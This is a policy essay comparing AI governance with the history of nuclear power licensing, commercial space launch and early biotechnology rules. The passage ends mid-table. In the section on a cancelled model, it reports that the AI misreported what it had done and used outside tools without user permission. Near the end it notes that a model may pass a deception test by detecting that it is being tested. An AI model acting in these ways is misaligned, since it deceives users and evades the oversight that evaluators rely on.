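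No private company made plutonium for weapons on Hanford's scale, so there is no way to know whether one would have done better. The government built Hanford in a wartime hurry and expanded it during the Cold War, and a private owner in the same hurry might have made the same choices. Hanford's contamination was also gradual, so it is a poor guide to sudden catastrophes. The 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank at a Soviet state plutonium plant near Kyshtym is a better one. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people and didn't acknowledge the accident until 1989. That accident and the loss of NASA's space shuttle Challenger make it hard to believe that removing the profit motive removes the pressure to take risks.

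### A canceled model and calls for a slowdown

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help, but worse than its immediate predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went ahead without the user's permission, using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

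OpenAI had a more capable model nearly ready and faced strong competitors, yet it held the model back. This is evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always overrides safety. But the model's faults would also have annoyed customers, since a business doesn't want an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI therefore had commercial reasons to cancel the release, much as a reactor's owner has commercial reasons to avoid a shutdown. A harder test would be a model that customers liked and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

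The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Zeff describes the cancellation as rare for a major AI developer. Few models may have serious faults, or companies may usually release faulty models anyway, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing the test results for the released models.

Some people inside the companies don't think a company can slow down enough on its own. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call.

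In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Every frontier laboratory would have to assess its risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators on its premises. The government could block dangerous training. A company that had built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

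The race model shows why a company might sincerely want rules like these even if it wouldn't follow them alone. A team that raises only its own safety level becomes less likely to win, but if all the teams raise theirs by the same amount, each team's chance of winning stays the same and a disaster becomes less likely.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. Parts of the plan could have that effect, because risk assessments and resident evaluators would take a larger share of a small laboratory's budget than of Anthropic's or Google's. The waiting period is harder to explain as protection from competitors, because it would most disadvantage whichever company was ahead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders.

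The companies have so far given up very little by supporting such rules. Their support is good evidence that their leaders feel the pressure of the race, but weaker evidence that they would accept a law that made them lose their lead. American legislation could end the race among American companies, but the race with China could continue unless the Chinese government imposed similar limits on its own developers.

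## How atomic energy passed from state monopoly to licensed private industry

American nuclear power began as a complete government monopoly, and Congress later allowed companies to enter the industry under certain conditions. The order was reversed for railroads, which companies built before governments tried to control them.

### A monopoly by law

The Atomic Energy Act, which President Harry Truman signed on August 1, 1946, allowed only the federal government to own fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) or the plants that made or used it. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ran the program under five commissioners appointed by the president. The act also restricted patents and cooperation with other countries, and created a class of secrets called Restricted Data. Congress supervised the AEC through a Joint Committee of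 nine senators and nine representatives, which the agency had to keep "fully and currently informed."

*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, notes that some of the most conservative members of Congress championed this monopoly, though they had spent their careers fighting big government. The main argument in 1946 was over whether the military or civilians should run it.

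In 1950 an executive of the chemical company Monsanto proposed that the company build and run reactors at its own expense. Nuclear electricity would cost too much to compete with other power, so Monsanto hoped to make up the difference by selling plutonium from the same reactors to the government. The AEC's staff recommended letting Monsanto study the agency's secret reactor program, and from 1951 the agency gave security clearances to engineers from several groups of companies so that they could assess reactor designs. The law still barred the companies from owning a reactor.

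### What Congress allowed in 1954

The United States didn't need nuclear electricity in the early 1950s, and forecasts put the need at least a generation away. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that officials mainly feared losing prestige if Britain or the Soviet Union developed it first. Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, warned in 1953 that countries short of power would move toward the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race." President Dwight Eisenhower also wanted a peaceful use of the atom as a counterpart to the hydrogen bomb, and believed that private industry would develop one at the least cost to the public.

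Eisenhower signed a new Atomic Energy Act on August 30, 1954. It let companies own reactors under AEC licenses and get access to much of the technical information they needed. The drafters copied the licensing provisions almost word for word from the 1934 law on broadcasting and telephones.

Democrats objected that the law would give away technology the public had paid for. A few companies had learned the work as government contractors and might have used their patents to keep others out, so Congress made the holders of such patents license them to competitors for five years.

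The government kept ownership of the fuel. The AEC thought it impractical to let companies own reactors but not the uranium inside them, and most of industry agreed. But the Joint Committee insisted on government ownership because it believed Congress would never let companies own enough material to make a bomb. A company therefore borrowed its fuel from the AEC, paid for what it used, and had to agree that the government would owe nothing if the fuel caused damage. If it lost its license, it could not legally get fuel from anyone else.

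The government monopoly on fuel lasted another ten years. On August 26, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson signed a law that let utilities own enriched uranium instead of leasing it. By then the AEC had been licensing private reactors for several years. It later called private ownership of fuel an important reason for the surge in reactor orders that followed, according to Holl and colleagues.

The 1954 act required the AEC to encourage the industry and also to protect "the health and safety of the public," which Congress hardly tried to define. The agency wrote its own safety rules and licensed each reactor in two steps. To get a construction permit, a company first had to offer "reasonable assurance" that the plant could operate safely at the site. It could leave some safety problems for later, but had to solve them all before the AEC would let it load fuel and start the reactor.

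### Why private money held back

Few companies hurried to use their new freedom. In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, pay for some of the research they did themselves, and waive fuel charges for seven years. By August, five utilities or groups of utilities had announced plans, two of them without government help. But nuclear plants cost much more than coal plants to build and run, and participants in a 1957 business symposium saw little prospect of profit for a decade.

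The first full-scale plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was mostly a government project. The AEC owned the reactor, which came out of the Navy's work on ship propulsion. The local utility provided the site and the generating equipment, ran the plant and bought the steam. According to Holl and colleagues, the more the AEC helped other companies, the more their plants would resemble Shippingport, but the less it helped, the less control it had over which reactors they built.

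Democrats on the Joint Committee thought the AEC was relying too much on private companies. In 1956 they backed a bill that would have required the AEC to build six large reactors itself. The Senate passed the bill, but the House sent it back to committee by 203 votes to 191. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had opposed the bill and was now under pressure to prove that private companies would build reactors without such a law.

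Companies also feared that an accident could cost them more than they owned. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's nuclear business, raised the problem with the Joint Committee in 1954. American insurers had never offered any industry more than $15 million of liability cover for one site. For nuclear power they formed pools and offered about $60 million per reactor, but were unwilling to offer much more. Consolidated Edison said it would finish its Indian Point plant near New York City but not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. In 1957 McCune told Congress that General Electric would stop work on the Dresden plant near Chicago unless the government provided cover.

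Representative Chet Holifield, a Democrat who favored public power, said that companies had demanded entry to the industry and were now "becoming a little coy."

### Estimating the damage

In May 1956, AEC commissioner Willard Libby gave the Joint Committee estimates for the worst accident the agency could imagine, in which a reactor released all its radioactive waste products after 100 days at full power. Such an accident at a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat might cause $50–200 million in property damage. In an area with 200–500 people per square mile, it might kill 20–50 people and expose another 300–500 to possibly harmful radiation.

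Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman and a former insurance executive, asked whether there was then any point in discussing damage above $500 million. But Libby's figures were for small reactors. A plant turns only about a quarter of its heat into electricity, so Libby's example would have supplied 25,000 kilowatts, an eighth of what the Dresden plant would produce. A month later the AEC sent the committee new estimates for plants of more realistic size:

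| Electrical output of plant | Share of radioactive products released | Damage to property |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 kilowatts | 1% | $2–8 million |
| 100,000 kilowatts | 100% | $130–600 million |
| 200,000 kilowatts (about the size of Dresden) | 100% | $180–900 million |

The AEC had almost no experience of reactor accidents, so these figures were theoretical, and the range for each plant shows how little the agency knew. It thought a full release was extremely unlikely but couldn't calculate the probability. Without a probability, insurers couldn't calculate a fair premium, and Congress couldn't estimate what a promise to pay would cost.

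### The layers of the Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Anderson wrote it with Representative Melvin Price, and it divided the cost of an accident into layers:

- **Private insurance.** The reactor's owner had to buy as much liability insurance as private companies would sell, which was about $60 million.
- **Government indemnity.** The government would pay the next $500 million of claims. Its promise also protected the companies that designed, built and supplied the reactor.
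- **A cap on liability.** Nobody would owe the victims more than the two layers combined, or about $560 million per accident. Congress could vote more money afterward but did not have to.

Suppose an accident at Dresden had done $900 million of damage, the top of the AEC's range. Insurers would have paid $60 million and the government $500 million, so victims would have received about 62 cents for each dollar lost unless Congress voted to cover the remaining $340 million.

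The $500 million figure had no technical basis. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's staff director, proposed it because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. The AEC had wanted the government to promise unlimited cover, partly because any limit might leave the public without full compensation. Anderson thought that budget-minded colleagues would refuse to approve an unlimited commitment, and the AEC accepted the limit to get a law passed.

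The indemnity had critics in both camps. A panel appointed by the Joint Committee reported in January 1956 that companies could gain experience for two or three more years before a lack of insurance would delay any substantial project. It called a federal program a threat to private enterprise and recommended one only as a last resort. Holifield objected on safety grounds. He saw the insurers' refusal to cover the full risk as evidence that the reactors were too dangerous to build near cities, and he thought protection from claims would encourage companies to take chances. He wanted the government to build reactors at remote sites until engineers knew more.

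Holifield had a point about incentives. Insurers and taxpayers would pay the claims, so even a rich utility would pay nothing beyond its premiums and fees. An accident could still destroy its very expensive reactor, which gave it a strong reason to avoid accidents, but that loss would be the same whether the accident harmed nobody outside the plant or contaminated a city. The indemnity's defenders replied that companies wouldn't build reactors without it, and that victims would be better off with $560 million than with claims against a bankrupt utility.

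The insurers may have done more for safety than the indemnity did. The insurance executives who studied reactors for the AEC in 1955 considered it "absolutely necessary" to keep a committee of safety experts and strict standards as a condition of licensing. The AEC's treatment of that committee soon became a public issue.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied for a permit to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. It would be a fast breeder, which turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and so makes at least as much fuel as it uses. Its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water.

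Engineers had little experience with breeders. The AEC had one small experimental breeder in Idaho, and the Fermi plant would produce nearly 60 times as much electricity. During a test in November 1955, the fuel rods in the Idaho reactor bent as they heated, which made the chain reaction run faster. The operator misunderstood an order and used a slow shutdown method. A scientist noticed and hit the emergency control, but part of the core melted in the accident, which lasted about two seconds.

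The AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the Fermi application in June 1956. It found no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe, but too little information to assure the AEC that the plant could run at that site "without public hazard." It also doubted that the necessary experiments would be finished in time. Some members wanted the company to build a full-size prototype at a remote site first. The Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks, part of the committee's more optimistic minority, explained that prototypes mainly protect against surprises that nobody has thought to test for.

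The report was confidential. Later that month, a congressman accused Strauss of letting private companies fall behind. Strauss replied that the Fermi group would break ground on August 8 and that he planned to attend, although the agency he chaired still had to decide whether to allow the project. The next day Murray, who often clashed with Strauss, told the same congressional committee what the safety experts had concluded.

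The Joint Committee asked for the full report but refused to accept a copy when the AEC asked it to keep the document confidential. Michigan's governor also asked for the report, and the AEC refused. In early August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional" to stress that the company still had to prove the reactor safe before running it. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted, "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," but argued that waiting might delay a very important program.

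The permit was easier to defend than the secrecy, because a reactor without fuel can't release radiation and the company was risking its own money. The safety committee's chairman privately told the other members that the permit was satisfactory for the time being, because the AEC had promised more research. But each year of construction would make it harder to refuse the operating license, since a refusal would waste the company's investment and embarrass the agency that had encouraged it. The dispute went on to the courts, and by 1964 the reactor was running at low power.

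Anderson used the indemnity bill, which protected the industry from lawsuits, to change how the AEC worked. He added clauses that made the safety committee permanent by law, required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on license applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three but wanted the indemnity too much to fight them, and they passed with the bill.

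### One agency with two jobs

Anderson had also asked the Joint Committee's staff whether one agency should promote nuclear power and another regulate it. The staff advised against the split in the 1950s, mainly because few qualified people would want a job that involved only regulation.

The conflict between the AEC's two jobs got worse as the industry grew. Between 1965 and 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about 50%, but its licensing and inspection work by about 600%. New reactors were also much larger, and experts realized that a melted core might break through the containment building, which they had treated as the last barrier between an accident and the public. So safety now depended on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at full size.

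The AEC had planned a test reactor for this purpose, but it moved money from that project and other safety research to its breeder program. In small-scale tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency cooling water escaped without reaching the model core. The model was only nine inches high and differed from a real reactor in important ways, so the tests didn't prove that the systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee, while AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg was seeking President Richard Nixon's support for the breeder. The agency still issued new rules in June 1971, which forced some plants to run at lower temperatures.

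Environmentalists won a major case against the AEC in July 1971, when a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not properly considered the environmental effects of new plants. Its next chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry leaders that October not to expect the agency to fight their "political, social, and commercial battles." Critics still compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Many in the industry were also unhappy, because licensing had become slow. After the oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for a separate licensing agency, presumably to speed up licensing.

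In 1974 Congress split the AEC into the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over development, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing and safety. Independence alone did not make the NRC a good regulator. In 1979 about half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Similar faults had occurred at other plants, but nobody had connected the reports.

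Walker and Wellock judge that the AEC's promotional and military work gradually damaged its credibility on safety. They wrote as historians at the NRC, which has an interest in showing that its predecessor's jobs of promoting and regulating atomic energy were incompatible. But they also credit the AEC's staff with careful regulation, and the decision to withhold the cooling tests is hard to explain without a conflict between the two jobs.

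### Did the government create the industry or distort it?

Government money and promises brought the nuclear industry into being sooner. The government developed the technology, lent the fuel and covered the largest risks when companies saw little profit in building reactors. McCune had a commercial interest in telling Congress that General Electric would stop work, but the utilities took much the same position.

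There is also good evidence that this support distorted the industry. The support favored reactors cooled by ordinary water, largely because the Navy had already developed one for submarines. In a 1962 report to President Kennedy, the AEC admitted that its programs had helped produce an industry with too much capital and too little work. The country could have waited for nuclear power, since it had plenty of coal and oil.

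Private companies then distorted the market too, by selling plants below cost. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the whole Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to attract other customers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them three or four times as large as Indian Point, which had been the largest plant in service a few years earlier. The government had not ordered these plants or set their prices, but it had limited their owners' liability for accidents, and its regulators had to judge designs for which there was little operating experience.

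The government probably distorted the industry most through timing. It pushed companies to build reactors before they, their insurers or its own safety advisers were ready, because it wanted to win a race for prestige.

### What carries over to AI

Utilities had no right to own a reactor until Congress gave them one in 1954, so they accepted licensing as a condition of entry. AI companies already own their models and sell access to them, so a licensing law would take away a freedom they have. They could also draw on much more money and many more customers to oppose it than the nuclear industry could in 1954.

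The government also has no equivalent of the fuel lease. Model weights would be a poor substitute for uranium even if the government owned them, because a company can copy them and they never run out. Computing power is closer to nuclear fuel because a model needs it constantly, but private companies own most of it. A company that rents out chips could cut off a developer, as the AEC could have cut off a utility, but it has no public duty to do so and would lose a large customer.

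Anderson's bargain of 1957 may be easier to copy. The nuclear industry wanted protection from lawsuits, and in return Congress made it accept published safety reports and public hearings. If AI companies ask for limits on their liability or public help with data centers, Congress could set similar conditions. But Congress would have less bargaining power than Anderson did, because AI companies have gone ahead without an indemnity, whereas Consolidated Edison wouldn't load its fuel without one.

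Licensing in two steps would also protect the public less well for AI than it did for reactors. A reactor is harmless until someone loads the fuel, so the AEC could let construction begin and settle the safety questions later. An AI model can do harm before its release if someone steals the weights or the company uses it carelessly in its own work. Some checks would therefore have to come before or during training, as they would under Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous training.

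Congress could make an agency that does not promote the AI industry responsible for AI safety. That would avoid the AEC's conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it, though the new agency would have to compete with AI companies for the few people who understand the models. It would also answer to a president and a Congress that want to stay ahead of China. Strauss and Vance faced similar pressure over the Soviet Union when they approved the Fermi permit, and a separate agency would not have removed that pressure.

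## How space launch moved from government programs to private firms

In the early 1980s, American companies that wanted a satellite in orbit could buy room on the Space Shuttle, which NASA owned and flew. By 2025, SpaceX, a private company, was carrying about four-fifths of the mass launched to orbit worldwide, and NASA was one of its customers. As with nuclear power, Congress passed a law to bring companies into the launch business. But satellite owners were already paying for launches, so the main problem for launch companies was competing with the government's subsidized prices.

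### The 1984 act and the loss of Challenger

President Ronald Reagan announced in November 1983 that the Department of Transportation should license private launches, according to The Space Review. The U.S. Congress' *Commercial Space Launch Act* (1984) made the department responsible for both licensing launches and promoting the industry, the same combination of regulating and promoting that had damaged the AEC's credibility a decade earlier. The law limited regulation to what safety, national security, foreign policy and international obligations required. It also helped companies get surplus government rockets at market value and use spare capacity at government launch sites for no more than the government's direct costs.

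The licensing law didn't create much of an industry by itself. In *Commercial Space News Briefing*, Transportation Secretary Dole (1986) said that the department had expected to help companies mainly by removing regulations, but found that the greatest barrier was the subsidized Shuttle, which had drawn companies into "a losing contest against their own government."

That contest ended because the Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. In August, Reagan announced that NASA would "no longer be in the business of launching private satellites" (Reagan Library, 1986). The remaining Shuttles couldn't clear the backlog of satellites, and taking routine satellites off the Shuttle would ease the pressure to launch, which the commission that investigated the accident had warned about.

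Private companies could take over quickly because they had been building rockets for the government for 25 years. Dole gave success rates of 93% for the Delta, 94% for the Titan and 96% for the Atlas-Centaur, compared with 78% for Europe's Ariane. Dole was promoting the industry, but the rates show that the companies started with well-tested designs, which public money had largely paid for.

NASA was reluctant to give up control of launches. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), an official NASA history, reports that the agency tried to keep its satellite customers after the Challenger accident. It also resisted proposals to buy launches instead of rockets, which supporters said would save 25%. NASA began buying launches in 1988, and in 1990 Congress required it to do so for its main payloads.

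### Paying for milestones

In 2005 NASA needed a way to supply the International Space Station once the Shuttle retired. Its administrator, Michael Griffin, set aside $500 million over five years to help companies develop cargo rockets and spacecraft. Griffin compared the arrangement to paying for a custom-built house, where the builder gets some money once the foundation is in and more when the roof is on.

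Suppose a milestone is worth $20 million and the company spends $35 million to reach it. Under a cost-plus contract, NASA would pay the $35 million plus a fee. Under the cargo agreements, NASA would pay $20 million after the company met the milestone, and the company would cover the other $15 million. If the company never met the milestone, NASA would pay nothing for it.

NASA also didn't intend the payments to cover the whole cost of development, as an ordinary fixed-price contract would. The company would own the rocket, keep most of the rights to its inventions, and be free to sell launches to anyone. A company could justify investing its own money only if it expected other customers. DuPont could not have accepted such terms for the Hanford plutonium plant, because the government was its only possible buyer.

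NASA also gave up much of its control over design, specifying the service it needed and letting the companies decide how to provide it. At most 14 civil servants worked in the program office, whereas traditional programs had hundreds of government employees monitoring the technical work.

In August 2006 NASA promised up to $278 million to Elon Musk's SpaceX and $206 million to Rocketplane Kistler. NASA ended the second agreement in October 2007 because Rocketplane Kistler had failed to raise enough private money. The agency still had $170 million for a replacement, Orbital Sciences, so the failure cost it at most $36 million. SpaceX delivered its first cargo to the International Space Station in May 2012, and Orbital followed in September 2013.

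By Hackler's figures, SpaceX put $454 million into developing and demonstrating its system and NASA put in $396 million. NASA's support was worth more than that contribution. In December 2008, the agency signed contracts for 12 SpaceX cargo flights at $1.6 billion and eight Orbital flights at $1.9 billion, before either company had delivered anything. A large order from a reliable customer presumably made it easier to raise private money. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that without NASA the company would probably be "limping along."

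### How much cheaper was Falcon 9?

NASA used a cost model to estimate, in two rounds, what SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost to develop under different approaches (*Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates*, 2011). The last row of the table shows the second-round cost-plus estimate without the contractor's fee, program support and a reserve for unexpected costs, because the fixed-price estimate also leaves these out.

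| Estimate, in 2010 dollars | Traditional approach | Commercial approach |
|---|---|---|
| First round, both cost-plus | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
| Second round, cost-plus and fixed-price | $1,383 million | $443 million |
| Second round, same items in both | $900 million | $443 million |

SpaceX's actual cost was lower still. Musk put it at just over $300 million in *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, while Hackler puts the cost of developing and demonstrating the rocket at about $400 million. Hackler adds that this was up to ten times less than projected, but that ratio uses the first-round estimate of nearly $4 billion. NASA staff then visited SpaceX and corrected the inputs to that estimate. For example, the rocket reused more parts from the smaller Falcon 1 than they had assumed, and they had entered the weight of some structures as electronics. The cost-plus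 estimate fell by almost two-thirds, even though the second round included two test rockets instead of one.

When both estimates cover the same items, the traditional approach costs about twice as much in the model. Even this is weak evidence about the effect of contracts, because the difference comes from the modelers' own assumptions. They described the fixed-price team as efficient and lean, with stable requirements and no government oversight, and the cost-plus team as the opposite. The model also had no data from commercial projects.

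NASA did not analyze in detail why SpaceX's costs were so low. SpaceX credited a small workforce, full use of its facilities, and doing most of the work itself, since it estimated that each dollar of work sent to a subcontractor cost $3 to $5. A company with a cost-plus contract could do the same, but would have less reason to. The milestone payments probably helped, but Orbital had the same kind of agreement and charged NASA about $238 million per cargo flight, compared with SpaceX's $133 million. The flights weren't identical, but a gap that large suggests the company mattered as well as the contract.

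### SpaceX's position in 2026

SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets in 2025, about 85% of American orbital launches and nearly twice China's total, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets into orbit in 2025* (2026). Kadoa, a company that sells business data, reports in *SpaceX has launched more mass than the rest of the world combined* (2026) that SpaceX carried 2,330 tonnes to orbit in 2025, 81% of the world's total, up from 121 tonnes in 2019. In 2026 it had carried 1,683 tonnes by November 14, a somewhat slower pace than in 2025.

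Wall (2026) reported in *Launch monster* that by June 2026 SpaceX had launched more satellites than everyone else in history combined. Many were for Starlink, its own internet service, so this comparison overstates SpaceX's share of the launches that other organizations buy. Starlink also made SpaceX its own largest customer, so the company needed NASA's orders much less than it had in 2008.

SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, and then sold shares to the public in June 2026. The sale raised $75 billion, a record until Anthropic's sale in November. Ruwitch (2026), in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, counted it as the first of three very large share sales expected from AI companies that year. The shares rose about 19% on the first day, from $135 to around $161, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX went public on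 Friday in the largest stock market debut* (2026). Because of the merger, SpaceX now owns the leading launch business and a frontier AI developer, along with the Colossus data centers that Anthropic rents.

### What the government kept

The federal government can still stop launches now that private firms own the rockets. Under the 1984 act, anyone launching from the United States needs a license, as do American companies launching abroad. The transportation secretary, who has since delegated this work to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), must normally decide on an application within 180 days. The secretary can immediately halt a licensed launch for safety, national security or foreign policy reasons, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. License holders must also admit federal observers to their launch sites and to the factories where their contractors build the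 rockets. Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside AI laboratories would put AI companies in a similar position.

Launch insurance resembles the first two layers of the Price-Anderson Act. The FAA calculates a "maximum probable loss" to people and property not involved in the launch, and the company must show it can cover that amount. According to SpaceNews, the government pays claims above that amount, up to a much higher limit. If the FAA set the amount at $200 million and a crash did $500 million of damage, insurers would pay $200 million and taxpayers $300 million. Congress extended this federal coverage through September 2028.

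Export controls limit who can obtain launch technology. A rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent, so US law treats much launch technology as a weapon. Companies need government permission to send it abroad or to show certain designs to a foreign engineer in the United States. In the 1987 Missile Technology Control Regime, the United States and its main allies also agreed to a strong presumption against exporting rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers.

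These rules rely on rockets launching from a known place on a known date, which lets officials review each flight beforehand and watch it happen. But a company can train an AI model or use it internally without any visible event.

### Passengers without safety rules

Congress has been much less willing to regulate passenger safety. In 2004 it barred the FAA, with few exceptions, from making rules to protect people on board private spacecraft. The agency can still protect the public on the ground and set standards for crew training. Companies must warn passengers of the risks and get their written consent.

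Supporters call the moratorium a "learning period", during which companies can try different designs before regulators settle on standards. It was due to end in 2012, after eight years. Congress has extended it several times, and it now ends on January 1, 2028, according to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*. SpaceNews reported that the latest extension was a priority for the industry. By 2028 the exemption will have lasted more than 23 years, which suggests that companies with an established exemption can defend it for a long time.

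The safety record has given Congress little reason to end it. As of May 2025, no passenger, government astronaut or member of the public had died on a commercial human spaceflight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*, although a 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo killed one crew member. But companies have flown too few people on too few flights to rule out a serious risk. The Shuttle made 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident.

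The case for letting people take risks is also much weaker when those risks fall on others. Congress recognized this by keeping the FAA's rules protecting people on the ground. A similar learning period for AI could cover harms that informed users accept for themselves, but not a cyberattack or pandemic that a model helped someone cause.

### When NASA could no longer walk away

NASA could drop Rocketplane Kistler in 2007 because the cargo program was a backup, which some of its engineers called a "side bet." But President Barack Obama canceled NASA's delayed replacement for the Shuttle in February 2010, and the last Shuttle flew in July 2011. In spring 2011, NASA told Congress that it was "depending on our commercial cargo partners," and Hackler writes that the companies had become "too important to fail."

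NASA responded by adding $288 million to the program's original $500 million, partly for work to reduce the risk of failure or delay. Its contribution to SpaceX rose from $278 million to $396 million. The extra money may have been well spent, as both companies went on to deliver cargo. Still, the increase shows that a fixed price protects a government only as long as the government can accept the supplier's failure. NASA kept some protection by supporting two companies, so that neither could stop all deliveries by itself.

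For flights with astronauts, NASA took back some control. It again shared development costs with competing companies, but in December 2012 it added traditional contracts of about $10 million each with Boeing, Sierra Nevada and SpaceX. The contracts gave NASA the oversight it considered necessary for safety.

During the war in Ukraine, a company's decision affected a military operation. Ukraine's armed forces relied heavily on Starlink for communications after Russia's invasion in 2022. In September 2023 Musk wrote that SpaceX had refused an emergency request to activate the service as far as Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, because the evident purpose was to attack the Russian fleet there. By the time he wrote this, the US Defense Department had announced a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. A contract can oblige a company to provide service it could previously refuse,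 but the department kept the terms secret.

SpaceX's size also makes the government's legal powers harder to use. The transportation secretary could suspend its licenses, but that would ground most of the country's launches. The merger with xAI may extend this problem to AI, since any agency that wanted to impose a costly rule on SpaceX's AI business would have to confront the government's most important launch company.

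### An anchor customer that AI companies don't need

Launch companies began with rocket designs that the government had paid for, and they flew from government sites. NASA was their anchor customer, meaning that its large, dependable orders supported them as new businesses. AI companies also built on public research, but they have no anchor customer and earn most of their revenue from businesses and consumers.

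NASA's $788 million helped create two new cargo systems and gave the agency a say in what they could do. Anthropic takes in about that much every five days, so a government would have to spend far more than NASA did to have the same influence over a whole AI company. If persuasion and purchasing fail, a government may turn to its legal powers, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

Milestone payments may work better for things that AI customers don't buy. A government could offer fixed sums for a reliable method of detecting deception in a model, or for a data center that could withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence service, and pay only after independent testers confirmed the result. Companies would need a reason to contribute their own money, as SpaceX had. They might share the cost of better security because it would protect their models from theft, but a safety method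 that mainly protected outsiders would probably need full public funding. Success would also be harder to define than it was for NASA, which could see whether a spacecraft had reached the space station. A model may pass a test for deception only because it detected that it was being tested.

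## How voluntary rules worked in commercial biotechnology after Asilomar

Unlike reactor owners and launch companies, the first genetic engineering companies did not need federal licenses. For about a decade, the main safety rules for their laboratories were ones they had agreed to follow. Most seem to have followed them, which makes biotechnology the most encouraging precedent for AI companies' voluntary safety commitments.

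### An experiment that biologists put off

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1972 researchers at Stanford University had an easy way to do this, using an enzyme called EcoRI that cuts DNA and leaves ends that stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. Scientists can use the enzyme to join a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and then put the plasmid into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the gene and may also make the gene's product, such as insulin.

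Researchers usually worked with *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Most laboratories used a strain called K12, which scientists generally believed could no longer survive outside the laboratory. But microbiologists feared that K12 carrying new genes might come into contact with the strains inside people and create a health hazard (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). Many early researchers had trained as biochemists and knew little about handling germs.

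In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to see whether *E. coli* would copy the virus's genes. A microbiologist telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Mertz made the combined molecules in 1972 but sterilized them instead of putting them into bacteria.

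In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) put recombinant plasmids into bacteria. Alarmed colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

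### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how the work could resume. The organizers kept human genetic engineering and military uses of the technique off the agenda.

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how lawyers spent an evening warning the scientists about lawsuits and suggested that the secretary of labor might set their rules. This made the scientists more determined to agree among themselves. The next morning they voted to resume most experiments with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement. A day later an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

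NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They banned some experiments and assigned most others a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. OTA's *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a 1981 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, lists the physical levels:

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
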